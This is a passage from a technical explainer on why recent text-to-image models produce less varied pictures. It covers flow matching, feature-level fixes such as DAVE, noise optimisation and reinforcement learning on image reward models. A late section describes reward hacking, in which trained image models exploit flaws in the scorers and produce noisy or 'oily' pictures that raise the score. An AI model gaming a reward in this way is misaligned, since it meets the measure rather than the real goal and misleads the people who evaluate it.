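The drawback that Stability AI described is harder to confirm. Zhang and colleagues found that Large's average aesthetic score stayed fairly stable between one-word and eight-word prompts, so vague prompts did not make its pictures much less attractive on average. However, an average can't show whether quality varied from one seed to the next.

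Distillation removes much of the variation that the company wanted to keep. The same release note covered Large Turbo, but in tests by Wang, Wu and colleagues, its pictures for a given prompt were far more alike than those from Large. Few-step versions of Medium also lose variety, although methods such as ReSeed can restore some of it.

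## FLUX.1 and Qwen-Image: why different noise leads to similar pictures

FLUX.1, Qwen-Image and Stable Diffusion 3.5 are large transformers, and their developers trained them by flow matching. Instead of the noise in a latent, the network predicts a velocity, which is the direction and speed at which the latent should move to become a picture. Each training example pairs the latent x of a real picture with a random noise array z and mixes the two:

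xₜ = (1 − t) · z + t · x

At t = 0 this is pure noise, and at t = 1 it is the picture. In between, the mixture moves along a straight line with velocity x − z, so training reduces the squared error

‖v(xₜ, t, c) − (x − z)‖²

where v is the network's prediction and c is the caption. To generate a picture, the sampler starts from the initial noise and repeatedly moves the latent a short way along the predicted velocity.

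At the first step, the noise contains no information about which picture to produce, because training paired noise and pictures at random. The prediction with the lowest squared error is therefore the average picture for the caption, minus the noise. With the prompt "a dog", every seed starts towards the same blur of all dogs, and differences in layout have to develop over the following steps. Even from this shared start, a network with perfectly accurate velocities would turn random noise into the full range of pictures. Networks that predict noise start in much the same way, so flow matching alone can't explain why newer models vary less than early Stable Diffusion.

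### An average that hardly depends on the seed

In June 2026, Kwon and colleagues looked for the loss of variety inside the network. Each block in a transformer produces a list of features for every patch of the latent. They split these features into their average over all patches, μ, and each patch's difference from that average. The average describes what the whole picture has in common, such as its general content and colour, while the differences describe where things are.

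The researchers ran Stable Diffusion 3 with 100 seeds per prompt and compared the averages. The table also gives the average's share of the features' energy (the sum of their squares) and how much the finished picture changed when they weakened the average during those steps.

| Steps (of 28) | Similarity of the average across seeds | Share of energy | Change in the picture (LPIPS) |
|---|---|---|---|
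| First five | 0.975 | 51% | 0.717 |
| Middle five | 0.893 | 30% | 0.113 |
| Last four | 0.756 | 30% | 0.095 |

High similarity in the first steps is unsurprising, because the input is still almost pure noise, and random noise mostly cancels out when averaged over many patches, whatever the network. Kwon and colleagues did not measure an older model whose pictures vary a lot between seeds, so these figures don't show whether 0.975 is unusually high.

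They also give a mathematical argument that early agreement limits later variety. If the averages of two runs differ by at most ε at time t*, then at the end they differ by at most

ε · exp(L · (1 − t*))

where L limits how fast the network's velocities can pull the two runs apart. But the argument requires only that L is finite. If L were 10 and the runs agreed closely at t* = 0.15, the difference could still grow almost 5,000-fold, so the limit might have no practical effect.

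The experiments in which they changed the average are better evidence. Their method, DAVE, replaces a block's features h with

ĥ = α · μ + (h − μ)

where α is between 0.2 and 0.5. Suppose a feature averages 1.0 over the picture and equals 1.3 in one patch and 0.7 in another. With α = 0.5, the two patches get 0.8 and 0.2. They still differ by 0.6, but the part they share is only half as large, so the differences between patches count for more in the next block. DAVE does this in a single block for the first 15 to 20% of the steps and needs no training. Strengthening the average instead of weakening it hardly changed the pictures.

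### DAVE in three models

Kwon and colleagues tested DAVE on Stable Diffusion 3.5, FLUX.1-dev and SANA 1.5, a later version of Sana. They made ten pictures for each of 1,000 ImageNet category names and 500 COCO captions. For comparison, they also ran the unmodified models at a guidance scale of 2 instead of the defaults of 7, 3.5 and 4.5. The table gives Vendi scores computed from CLIP features, with a maximum of ten.

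| Model | Prompts | Unmodified | Guidance scale 2 | DAVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | Category names | 1.71 | 2.05 | 2.33 |
| FLUX.1-dev | Category names | 1.88 | 2.09 | 2.26 |
| SANA 1.5 | Category names | 1.59 | 1.80 | 2.20 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | COCO captions | 2.29 | 1.83 | 2.55 |
| FLUX.1-dev | COCO captions | 1.68 | 1.73 | 1.87 |
| SANA 1.5 | COCO captions | 1.60 | 1.81 | 2.08 |

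DAVE raised the score in all six tests. With category names, recall also rose, from 0.26 to 0.65 in Stable Diffusion 3.5, from 0.31 to 0.51 in FLUX.1-dev and from 0.16 to 0.53 in SANA 1.5. Prompt following fell only slightly, and less than at a guidance scale of 2. Quality fell more in some cases. On the COCO captions, the precision of Stable Diffusion 3.5 dropped from 0.82 to 0.69.

With category names, lowering the guidance scale achieved between a third and just over half of DAVE's gain in the Vendi score, and it gave a better FID than DAVE in all three models. Part of the loss of variety that DAVE repairs may therefore come from guidance, even in FLUX.1-dev, where guidance distillation has built the effect of the guidance scale into the network.

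However, the Vendi scores rose with guidance, which normally reduces variety. Lower guidance reduced the score for Stable Diffusion 3.5 on the COCO captions, and in a separate test of the unmodified Stable Diffusion 3, the score rose from 2.54 at a guidance scale of 3 to 4.19 at 10. Distortions from strong guidance may have inflated the score, as they can in older models. At a scale of 10, DAVE raised the score further, to 5.37, but precision fell from 0.85 to 0.67, so some of that gain probably comes from faulty pictures. At a scale of 3, DAVE lowered the score to 2.31. It did, however, raise recall at every scale.

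DAVE adds almost no time. A picture from Stable Diffusion 3 took 2.20 seconds with or without it. It also works on a distilled model, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo, where it raised the Vendi score from 1.38 to 1.64 without reducing prompt following.

The effect of weakening the average depended on the block. In Stable Diffusion 3.5, weakening it in blocks 1 to 3 mostly changed colour, while block 0 often changed the size of the subject and block 14 tended to make textures coarser. The pattern was different in FLUX.1-dev. Users can't yet rely on this to vary one attribute at a time, but it suggests that the seed's influence on colour and on size might need separate fixes.

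### Pushing a set of pictures apart

DAVE treats each picture separately. In *Don't Settle at the Mode!* (June 2026), Bhat, Parihar and colleagues instead generate a set of pictures together and push their internal features apart. In a simple first test on FLUX.1-dev, adding random noise to the features made the pictures more varied and caused only mild faults, whereas adding noise to the latent itself ruined the pictures.

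Their method, feature self-guidance, replaces the random noise with a calculated push. For the features hᵢ of the pictures in a set, it computes

G = ln(average over pairs of exp(sim(hᵢ, hⱼ)/0.5))

where sim is cosine similarity. G is high when the pictures' features are alike. The program changes the features 30 times in the direction that lowers G, then passes them through the same block again, which pulls them back towards values the network normally produces. It blends the two versions and continues as usual. In FLUX.1-dev this happens only in the second of 57 blocks, and only during the first fifth of the process.

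Bhat and colleagues made eight pictures for each of GenEval's 553 short prompts. The Vendi scores use DINOv2 features and have a maximum of eight. The second column gives the average similarity between pairs of the unmodified model's pictures, as measured by a network that detects copied images.

| Model | Similarity, unmodified | Vendi, unmodified | Vendi, self-guidance | CLIPScore, unmodified | CLIPScore, self-guidance |
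|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Image | 0.19 | 3.50 | 3.65 | 31.3 | 31.4 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 0.32 | 2.77 | 3.57 | 32.4 | 32.1 |
| FLUX.2 klein | 0.41 | 2.14 | 2.73 | 33.8 | 33.3 |
| SANA 1.5 | 0.46 | 1.93 | 2.14 | 33.3 | 33.1 |

The gain was large in both FLUX models and small in Qwen-Image. In FLUX.1-dev, generation time rose from 1.59 to 1.70 seconds, and the PickScore for human preference fell from 23.4 to 22.9.

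Bhat and colleagues tried CADS, which adds noise to the encoded prompt, on FLUX.1-dev. The Vendi score, which measures variety, reached 7.31 out of 8, but the CLIPScore fell to 18.1 because the pictures no longer matched the prompts. The researchers used one fixed noise setting, so a milder one might have worked better.

### How varied Qwen-Image is

The most surprising result in the table is that the unmodified Qwen-Image was the most varied of the four models. *T-DIG* found it the least varied model, below FLUX.2 klein, and Ruan and colleagues found it less varied than a version of FLUX.1.

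The prompts may explain part of the disagreement. Ruan and colleagues used very long prompts, while a typical GenEval prompt is "a photo of a bear". FLUX.1-dev's score fell from 2.77 to 2.35 when Bhat and colleagues switched to a benchmark of detailed prompts. But *T-DIG* did not use such long prompts, so length can't explain all of the disagreement.

Faulty pictures may also have raised Qwen-Image's score. The model had the lowest CLIPScore of the four and a lower PickScore than FLUX.1-dev, although it is usually one of the better models at following prompts. Bhat and colleagues generated pictures at 512 pixels, a small size for a model of this kind, which might have caused more errors.

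The similarity figures can also be roughly compared with one for a model from 2022. *Diverse Text-to-Image Generation via Contrastive Noise Optimization* reports an average similarity of 0.14 for Stable Diffusion 1.5, using GenEval prompts and the same copy-detection network. All four newer models score higher, from 0.19 for Qwen-Image to 0.46 for SANA 1.5. Two teams produced these figures with different settings, so small differences mean little, but the gap between Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SANA 1.5 is less likely to come from the settings alone.

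Qwen-Image's poor results as a source of training data are not conclusive evidence that its pictures lack variety, because those results also depend on whether the pictures resemble real photographs. So far, comparisons of pictures made from the same prompt indicate that Qwen-Image is less varied than Stable Diffusion 1.5, but the results conflict on whether it is less varied than FLUX.

### Where the loss appears and what causes it

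Both studies suggest that the loss of variety is related to what happens inside a transformer early in image generation. They don't show that transformers cause it, because a repair at one point in a network can work even if the problem comes from somewhere else.

The two studies found that different parts of FLUX.1-dev worked best. Kwon and colleagues weakened the average in block 30 and found suitable blocks from 19 to 40. Bhat and colleagues got their best results in block 2. Most of the gain had disappeared by block 3, where the Vendi score was 2.94 compared with 3.57 in block 2, and blocks 4 and 5 did no better. Both results can be right, because Bhat and colleagues didn't test the middle of the network and the two methods change the features in different ways, but together they don't point to a single bottleneck.

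According to Kwon and colleagues, the early agreement arises because neural networks pick up broad patterns more readily than fine ones and because squared error favours average predictions. Neither tendency is specific to transformers, and feature self-guidance also made faces more varied in an older U-Net model that generates pictures without a prompt, judging by sample pictures and a lower FID.

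Models with the same architecture can differ greatly in variety. This was true of the student models that Wang, Wu and colleagues distilled from FLUX.1-dev, and it is true of Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL, which are both U-Nets. Training choices can therefore reduce variety even when the architecture stays the same.

Li and colleagues, who developed DivIn, offer a different explanation centred on guidance. They argue that the guided process contracts where the prompt changes the network's estimate most, so a large region of starting noise leads to a small range of pictures. The improvement Kwon and colleagues got from lower guidance fits this explanation. So does the success of DAVE, if weakening the average offsets part of the prompt's influence. Neither experiment was designed to distinguish between the two explanations.

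Architecture could still make the problem worse. Testing this would require training a U-Net and a transformer of similar size on the same pictures and captions, then comparing them with and without guidance. FLUX.1, Qwen-Image and SANA differ from early Stable Diffusion in all of these respects, and neither study trained a new text-to-image model to separate their effects.

### Optimising the initial noise with image scores

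Other repairs leave the network alone and look for better starting noise. Harrington and colleagues treat the initial noise of SDXL-Turbo and FLUX.1 schnell as a set of numbers to adjust. For a set of B pictures from one prompt, their program lowers

L = −(λ_q/B) · Σ quality(xᵢ) − λ_d · variety(x₁, …, x_B) + (λ_r/B) · Σ penalty(zᵢ)

where zᵢ is the noise that produces picture xᵢ, and the λs set the weight of each term. The program generates four pictures, scores them, works out how each number in the noise affects the scores, and adjusts the noise slightly. Then it generates the pictures again.

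The penalty keeps each noise array at a plausible overall size. Squaring all d numbers in a random Gaussian array, adding them up and taking the square root nearly always gives about √d. For SDXL-Turbo at 512 pixels, d is 16,384, so the result should be close to 128. Without the penalty, the program could make the pictures differ by using noise far stronger or weaker than any seed would give.

In the main tests, the variety term was ln det(I + K), where K is the matrix of similarities also used for the Vendi score and I is the identity matrix. For four pictures, this ranges from 1.61 if they are all the same to 2.77 if every pair has zero similarity. The determinant rewards sets in which all four differ, whereas an average of pairwise distances can rise a lot when only one picture becomes very unusual. In a user study, people also preferred the sets made with the determinant.

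The large gain in variety in SDXL-Turbo, and the smaller one in FLUX.1 schnell, came with little loss of quality. Scores from the preference model HPSv2 rose slightly in SDXL-Turbo, from 0.284 to 0.292, and fell in schnell, from 0.304 to 0.293, but they aren't an independent check because the optimisation's quality term used HPSv2. On PickScore, which the optimisation didn't use, schnell fell only from 0.232 to 0.229. In a separate comparison over 80 simple prompts, people judged SDXL-Turbo's adjusted sets more varied than ordinary ones 89% of the time.

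The main drawback is time, even with models built to be fast. Each round takes about 0.35 seconds for SDXL-Turbo and 1.1 seconds for schnell on a data-centre graphics processor. The main tests allowed up to 150 rounds for SDXL-Turbo and 80 for schnell, so a set of four images could take 52 or 87 seconds. But much of the gain comes earlier. With SDXL-Turbo, six to twelve rounds were enough to beat a rival method that generates 64 candidates and keeps the four most varied.

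Different variety scores also lead to different failures. With DreamSim, the program sometimes blurred a picture, because a blurred picture scores as different from a sharp one. With a score based on colour, it produced plain backgrounds in different colours. With LPIPS, an object missing from the first picture, such as a surfboard, stayed missing.

Most of the changes to the noise were in its lowest frequencies, the broad variations across the whole array. Harrington and colleagues therefore tried a fix that needs much less computation. Without any optimisation, they slightly strengthened these broad variations in ordinary random noise, giving what they call pink noise. The Vendi score rose from 2.00 to 2.14 in SDXL-Turbo and from 2.01 to 2.21 in schnell, though schnell's preference score fell slightly. Much pinker noise gave patchy pictures.

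### A cheaper method that compares first estimates

Contrastive noise optimisation, from October 2025, avoids generating the pictures during the search. It uses only the network's first rough estimate of each finished picture, x̂ᵢ, and compares it with the estimate from the original noise, x̂ᵢ,ref:

L = −(1/B) · Σᵢ ln[ exp(sim(x̂ᵢ, x̂ᵢ,ref)/(γτ)) / Σⱼ exp(sim(x̂ᵢ, x̂ⱼ)/τ) ]

The top of the fraction rewards each estimate for staying close to where it started, which helps the images keep following the prompt. The bottom penalises estimates that resemble others in the set. With the usual τ of 0.1, a pair with a similarity of 0.9 counts about 55 times as much as a pair with a similarity of 0.5, so the method mostly separates near-duplicates. A smaller γ strengthens the pull towards the original estimate.

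The main experiments used only three updates, and the method skips the compute-heavy calculation of how the network's output changes with each change in the noise. The method added 5 to 7% to the time for a batch of five pictures in Stable Diffusion 1.5. The table shows average pairwise similarity and ImageReward scores.

| Model | Similarity before | Similarity after | ImageReward before | ImageReward after |
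|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.166 | 0.132 | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| SDXL | 0.217 | 0.162 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 0.303 | 0.291 | 1.03 | 1.02 |
| SDXL-Lightning | 0.287 | 0.229 | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| FLUX.1 schnell | 0.301 | 0.223 | 1.05 | 1.01 |

The method reduced similarity least in Stable Diffusion 3, the only many-step flow-matching model in the table. This may be because the model's first estimates are close to the average picture for the prompt, as flow-matching theory predicts, so the method has few differences to increase. Few-step models produce visibly clearer first estimates, and the method reduced similarity by at least a fifth in both of those tested.

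Bhat and colleagues independently tested the method on FLUX.1-dev with 12 updates. It raised the Vendi score from 2.77 to 3.46 out of 8, nearly as much as their own method did, but lowered PickScore more, from 23.4 to 22.7. Looking at the pictures, they thought the new variety was mostly in style, with little change in structure.

Optimising the noise can make the model get relations between objects wrong. When asked for a dog holding a yellow frisbee in its mouth, Stable Diffusion drew the scene correctly from ordinary noise, but after optimisation the dog sometimes wasn't holding the frisbee. Lowering γ corrected this but lost some variety. Multiplying the initial noise by up to 1.05 instead of optimising it had almost no effect on variety, and multiplying it by 1.15 made the pictures more alike and much worse.

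### Pictures that ordinary seeds rarely reach

If changing only the noise makes a model produce new pictures that still match the prompt, then its weights still contain what it needs to draw them. Repairs inside the network, including DAVE, feature self-guidance and the first-step biases of Tang and colleagues, are less direct evidence of this because they change how the model turns noise into a picture.

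Ordinary seeds sometimes lead to unusual pictures, but a user who tries only four or eight will seldom see them. The cleanest evidence for this comes from the rival method of choosing from many candidates, which changes neither the network nor the noise. It starts many pictures from ordinary seeds, drops some during generation, and keeps a varied few. In tests by Bhat and colleagues, eight pictures chosen from 128 candidates in FLUX.1-dev had a Vendi score of 3.61, compared with 2.77 for eight taken at random. Their CLIPScore was almost the same, at 32.4.

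In SDXL-Turbo, choosing four pictures out of 64 gave a score of 2.8, compared with the 4.0 that Harrington and colleagues reached by adjusting the noise. Some of their pictures may be too rare to appear among 64 seeds, and others may never appear with any seed. The adjusted arrays have the right overall size and spread of values, but their broad variations no longer match those of independent random numbers. A noise array can have the right size and spread even if a random number generator would practically never produce it.

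The adjusted sets also can't show how common each kind of picture is. A program that makes four pictures of a dog differ will return four different dogs whether the model draws the rarest of them once in ten seeds or once in a million. Li and colleagues also object that methods that push noise towards a target without adding fresh randomness tend to collapse the noise itself, so repeated runs could produce the same few results.

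Failing to find a picture is weak evidence that the model can't make it. The search on FLUX.1 schnell stopped at 2.8 distinct pictures out of four, and Harrington and colleagues found this model more sensitive to the settings than SDXL-Turbo. The model may have lost the missing variety, or a better search might still find it.

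## Reinforcement learning on image rewards: the DiverseGRPO experiments

Reward training makes a model's high-scoring pictures more likely, so its other pictures become rarer. If the training is strong enough, nearly every seed leads to the same kind of picture. In *Flow-GRPO*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) saw this when they trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on a score that predicts human preference, with no penalty for moving away from the original model. Measured picture quality held up, but the pictures settled into a single style and different seeds gave almost identical results.

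Training of this kind is now common. Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026), in *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, note that most of the open models on LMArena, a leaderboard based on people's votes, have had some training on human preferences. Some developers, including those of Z-Image, combine this training with distillation.

### From scores to training updates

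The score, or reward, can come from a network or from a fixed rule. PickScore, ImageReward and the HPS series are networks that learned from people's choices between pictures made for the same prompt. Rules suit prompts that a program can check. For counting, Flow-GRPO uses

r = 1 − |N_drawn − N_asked| / N_asked

so a picture with three giraffes instead of four earns 0.75.

Flow-GRPO and DanceGRPO, both from May 2025, adapt group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a method first used on language models. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026), a survey, describes explosive growth in research on Flow-GRPO since then. Each round of training works as follows:

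1. The model makes a group of pictures for one prompt, often about 24.
2. The scorer gives each picture a reward rᵢ.
3. The program compares each reward with the rest of the group: Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean) / standard deviation.
4. It changes the model's weights so that the denoising steps behind above-average pictures become more likely, and those behind below-average pictures less likely. A cap limits the size of each change.

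The fourth step needs a probability for every denoising step, which a deterministic sampler doesn't provide. Both methods therefore add fresh noise at each denoising step during training, in a way that in theory leaves the model's overall range of pictures unchanged. After training, the model can use a deterministic sampler again, so that the seed alone determines the picture.

*DanceGRPO* (Xue, Wu and colleagues, 2025) starts all the pictures in a group from the same initial noise, because different starting noise made its video training unstable. It also leaves out the penalty for moving away from the original model, because the penalty made little difference to its results.

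Dividing by the standard deviation magnifies small differences. If two pictures score 1.0 and two score 0.8, their values of A are +1 and −1. If the scores are instead 0.802 and 0.800, the values are still +1 and −1, although the gap is a hundredth as large and might mean nothing.

### Why a small preference is enough

The usual safeguard is a penalty based on KL divergence. Training then maximises

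average reward − β · D(p‖p_ref)

where p is the model in training, p_ref is the original model and β sets the strength of the penalty. The best possible result is

p(x) ∝ p_ref(x) · exp(r(x)/β)

Suppose the original model draws dogs from the front and from the side equally often, and the reward model scores front views 1.0 and side views 0.8. After ideal training, front views are exp(0.2/β) times as common as side views.

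| β | Front views | Side views | Effective number of views |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 45% | 1.99 |
| 0.1 | 88% | 12% | 1.44 |
| 0.05 | 98% | 2% | 1.09 |
| 0.02 | 99.995% | 0.005% | 1.00 |

So a scorer needs only a small, consistent taste for one composition to make the others disappear. (The β of a real GRPO run doesn't translate directly into this table, because the third step of each round rescales the rewards.)

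This is the reverse KL divergence used in distillation, and it gives only a small penalty when a kind of picture disappears. Eliminating side views adds a penalty of β · ln 2, or about 0.07 at β = 0.1, but raises the average reward by 0.1. At that setting, a model that has lost half its range scores higher on the training objective than the original model.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond the Dirac Delta* that the penalty also depends on which pictures the model makes. Once side views make up 1% of the output, only about 21% of groups of 24 pictures contain at least one. In the other groups, the training signal does not favour side views.

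Like the adversarial loss in distillation, the reward scores one picture at a time, so variety never raises the score. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues more generally that maximising the average reward in reinforcement learning creates the pressure to collapse, and that a KL penalty only opposes this pressure. The paper's remedy is to divide each outcome's reward by that outcome's current probability, so the model learns to produce outcomes in proportion to their rewards. In the dog example, that would give 56% front views.

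Another remedy scores whole sets of pictures. *Multi-Axis Max@K Reinforcement Learning for Representative Diversity in Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) defines several scores, one for each kind of picture that a set should include, and counts only the best picture on each:

G = Σ_d w_d · max r_d(x)

where w_d is the weight of kind d. With one score for front views and one for side views, a second front view adds nothing unless it is better than the first, while a side view adds to the total. The drawback is that someone has to choose the kinds in advance. The experiments use categories such as colour, perceived race and perceived gender.

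### The DiverseGRPO method

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *DiverseGRPO*, published in December 2025, followed variety through the course of training and changed both the reward and the penalty to protect it. They first describe how the loss builds up without a penalty. If w_k is the share of pictures of kind k, r̄_k their average reward and r̄ the average over all pictures, then

dw_k/dt = w_k · (r̄_k − r̄)

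Any kind of image that scores above average gains share until only the best kind is left. In the example with two views of a dog, front views reach 88% at t = 10 and 99.995% at t = 50, in the equation's units of time. These match the table's shares for β = 0.1 and β = 0.02 respectively, so in this simple model, stopping early has the same effect as a KL penalty. In practice the two differ. Flow-GRPO found that with a suitable penalty, the reward rose nearly as high as without one and quality was preserved, though training took longer.

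DiverseGRPO's first change is a bonus for rare pictures. The program measures the DreamSim distance between every pair of pictures in a group and sorts them into clusters of similar ones. A picture then receives

R = Q + 0.7 · √(N/n)

where Q is its ordinary reward, N the number of pictures for the prompt and n the number in its cluster. Suppose 12 of 16 dogs face the front and four stand sideways. The front views get 1.0 + 0.7 × 1.15 = 1.81, and the side views get 0.8 + 0.7 × 2 = 2.2. Training now makes side views more common, until they reach about 40% and the two rewards are equal. That balance depends on the scale of the scores and on the program sorting the pictures correctly.

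The second change concerns when the penalty applies. At each denoising step, Flow-GRPO's KL penalty is the squared distance between the latents predicted by the new and original models, divided by a term that grows with the noise added at that step. The noise is greatest at the start, so the penalty is weakest while the layout forms. To measure how much those steps matter, the researchers let pictures share the first part of their denoising path and then separate. The first third of the steps accounted for about 66% of the change in variety. DiverseGRPO therefore removes the division by the noise term and applies the penalty only to the first four steps, so that training can still change the later steps to improve the score.

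*Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) describes an earlier method that protects the same steps without changing the training. It blends the predictions of the original and reward-trained models during generation, relying mostly on the original model early and shifting to the reward-trained model later. This is similar to Gandikota and Bau's hybrids of slow and fast models.

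### DiverseGRPO's results

The team trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and FLUX.1-dev on PickScore, and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium also on HPSv3. As a baseline, they used Flow-GRPO without its KL penalty, because the penalty slowed the rise in quality. FID here compares the model's pictures before and after this training, so a lower figure means a smaller change.

| Model and reward | Method | DreamSim distance | FID from untrained model | ImageReward |
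|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD 3.5 Medium, PickScore | Flow-GRPO | 0.128 | 56.2 | 1.365 |
| | DiverseGRPO | 0.152 | 43.1 | 1.401 |
| FLUX.1-dev, PickScore | Flow-GRPO | 0.138 | 68.7 | 1.350 |
| | DiverseGRPO | 0.158 | 62.5 | 1.396 |
| SD 3.5 Medium, HPSv3 | Flow-GRPO | 0.163 | 34.0 | 1.304 |
| | DiverseGRPO | 0.185 | 29.8 | 1.324 |

Variety was 14 to 19% higher with DiverseGRPO. Some of that gain is expected because the bonus also relies on DreamSim, but the lower FIDs also suggest more variety. During training, variety fell more slowly under DiverseGRPO than under the ordinary method, while quality rose about equally under both. In one run, a side view of an elephant appeared at training step 720. The bonus helped preserve such views into the later stages, whereas ordinary training tended to lose them. The early penalty helped on its own, and adding the bonus helped further.

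The choice of reward model affected variety at least as much as DiverseGRPO did. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium produced more varied images after ordinary training on HPSv3 (0.163) than after DiverseGRPO training on PickScore (0.152). This doesn't establish that HPSv3 is the safer reward for preserving variety, because the HPSv3 run may have changed the model less, as its lower FID suggests.

### How much variety reward training removes

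The *DiverseGRPO* table gives no figures for the untrained models, so it can't show how much of the loss the method prevents. *Beyond the Dirac Delta* does report figures for its untrained models. Liu, Li and colleagues trained an early and a newer version of Stable Diffusion with several methods, including their own, DRIFT. The table shows their PickScore runs, with the reward rescaled to a 0–1 scale. The DreamSim figures are much higher than those in *DiverseGRPO*, so only comparisons within each study are meaningful.

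| Training | SD 1.5: DreamSim | SD 1.5: reward | SD 3.5 Medium: DreamSim | SD 3.5 Medium: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.748 | 0.27 | 0.647 | 0.17 |
| GRPO | 0.380 | 0.59 | 0.376 | 0.74 |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 0.415 | 0.55 | 0.401 | 0.74 |
| GARDO | 0.457 | 0.62 | 0.444 | 0.85 |
| DiverseGRPO | 0.450 | 0.65 | 0.440 | 0.86 |
| DRIFT | 0.570 | 0.92 | 0.469 | 0.91 |

Ordinary GRPO cut variety by 49% in Stable Diffusion 1.5 and by 42% in version 3.5 Medium. The Vendi score also fell by about half in both, from 79 to 37 and from 73 to 36. Version 1.5 was clearly more varied than version 3.5 before this training, but afterwards the two were about equal, and version 1.5 was far less varied than version 3.5 had been originally. Reward training can therefore reduce variety by more than the original difference between these two generations of Stable Diffusion, and it does so in both a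 U-Net (version 1.5) and a transformer (version 3.5).

DiverseGRPO prevented about a fifth of the loss in both models, and the KL penalty about a tenth. DRIFT prevented about half in version 1.5 and a third in version 3.5. It trains on groups of similar pictures, which tend to have similar rewards. It also adds noise to the encoded prompt, as CADS does, and gives a capped bonus to pictures that differ from the rest of their group. Because DRIFT also trains on DreamSim distances, the other measures are a fairer test, and its lead on them is smaller. In version 3.5, its Vendi score was 44.0, compared with 42.6 for DiverseGRPO. Training on HPSv2 instead of PickScore gave similar results, with GRPO cutting the DreamSim figure by about 40% in each model.

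### What the scorers reward

A scorer's taste matters if it determines which pictures survive. In the study by Mannering and colleagues, 47 people ranked sets of four faces, believing that all were AI-generated, though half were real photographs. Among the real faces in each set, people tended to rank the more attractive one higher even when asked to judge image quality, and the tendency was stronger when they were asked about aesthetic preference.

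Networks that learn from such choices pick up the same bias. The researchers edited 100 faces to strengthen or weaken each of 40 attributes, one at a time. Attractiveness correlated with the score more strongly than any other attribute did for HPSv2.1 (0.68), PickScore (0.64), HPSv3 (0.52) and MPS (0.49). For ImageReward, its correlation was only 0.30, perhaps because the raters' instructions put less weight on personal taste.

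Training on these scores changes the faces a model generates. After Stable Diffusion 1.5 was trained on HPSv2.1, its faces were more attractive, younger and more often female, and they varied less in attractiveness. The bias can override the prompt. When prompted for an unattractive face, PixArt-α generated faces with an average attractiveness of 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. Adjusting its initial noise to increase the HPSv2.1 score raised the average to 0.87.

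The bias extends beyond faces. *Universal Aesthetic Alignment Narrows Artistic Expression* (2025) tested HPSv3 on professional photographs with deliberate blur or grain. HPSv3 gave them lower scores than clean pictures, even when the prompt explicitly asked for these effects.

In *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured the effect on style. They trained FLUX.1-dev with Flow-GRPO, using HPS-v2.1 as the reward, then tested it with 3,200 prompts that named particular kinds of people, styles, layouts or lighting. The score for range of styles fell from 0.179 to 0.044, and the score for lighting and tone fell from 0.408 to 0.168. With a CLIP score added to the reward, the scores fell only to 0.133 and 0.316. Every prompt asked for something different, so these figures reflect a narrower default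 style rather than less variety between seeds, though the same scorer can cause both.

### Whether training removes only the bad pictures

Some of the pictures that disappear are ones people would have thrown away, so users lose little without them. In Flow-GRPO's tests, training on GenEval's rules raised the share of correct pictures from 63% to 95%, and fewer mistakes mean less measured variety.

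But much of the loss of variety brings almost no gain in quality. When the Flow-GRPO team trained on PickScore without a KL penalty, the average score rose from 21.72 to 23.41, but different seeds gave nearly the same picture. With the penalty, the score rose to 23.31, a gain about 94% as large, and different seeds still gave different pictures. In the DiverseGRPO tests, the more varied model also scored slightly higher on all four measures of quality and prompt following.

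*Beyond the Dirac Delta* compares quality at equal variety. At the same level of variety, training Stable Diffusion 1.5 on groups of pictures with similar rewards gave a 38% higher reward than training on groups with widely spread rewards. The amount of variety lost for a given level of quality therefore depends on the training method.

Experiments with rule-based rewards support this, because a rule can check whether the picture is correct. In *GARDO*, He, Ye and colleagues (2025) trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium for 2,000 steps on GenEval's rules. Variety in the table is the average distance between the DINOv3 features of pictures in a group, multiplied by 100. The run in the KL penalty row also did not divide by the standard deviation.

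| Training | GenEval | Variety | HPSv3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.63 | 21.84 | 9.70 |
| GRPO | 0.95 | 15.60 | 6.73 |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 0.81 | 21.73 | 10.17 |
| GARDO | 0.95 | 24.95 | 9.27 |

The KL penalty preserved variety but slowed learning. GARDO applies it only to the roughly 10% of pictures whose rewards look least trustworthy when compared with two other scorers. It also regularly replaces the reference model with a recent copy of the model being trained, and gives extra weight to good pictures that differ from their neighbours. The trained model was as accurate as one trained with ordinary GRPO and more varied than the model before reinforcement learning, so better prompt following doesn't have to make pictures more alike.

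Most of the quality figures come from scorers with the biases that Mannering and colleagues describe, and agreement between two such scorers is weak evidence of what people would choose. All of these scorers might give a low score to an unusual picture that a person would like.

### Lost variety and exploited flaws

Researchers often describe the loss of variety as a form of reward hacking, which means raising the score by exploiting flaws in the scorer. He and colleagues call a reward hackable if maximising it can leave a model worse by the true standard than it was before training. The result of ordinary GRPO in their GenEval experiment fits this definition. The pictures had the right objects, but also noise and blurred backgrounds, and their HPSv3 score fell by nearly a third. DanceGRPO's "oily" pictures from training on HPS-v2.1 alone are another example.

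Variety can disappear without any such flaw. In Flow-GRPO's PickScore experiment, different seeds came to produce similar images while separate measures of image quality held steady or improved. Even a perfect scorer would not prevent this. If people slightly preferred front views of dogs to side views, accurate scores of 1.0 for front views and 0.8 for side views would still lead to 99.995% front views at β = 0.02.

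The two problems therefore need different remedies. Chen and colleagues correct the scorer's bias towards glossy pictures, and Mannering and colleagues adjust scores to remove most of their link with attractiveness. Such corrections can change which pictures score highest, but keeping several kinds of picture in the model's output also requires a stronger penalty in the early steps or a reward that depends on the whole set.

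## Z-Image: one model family at three stages of training

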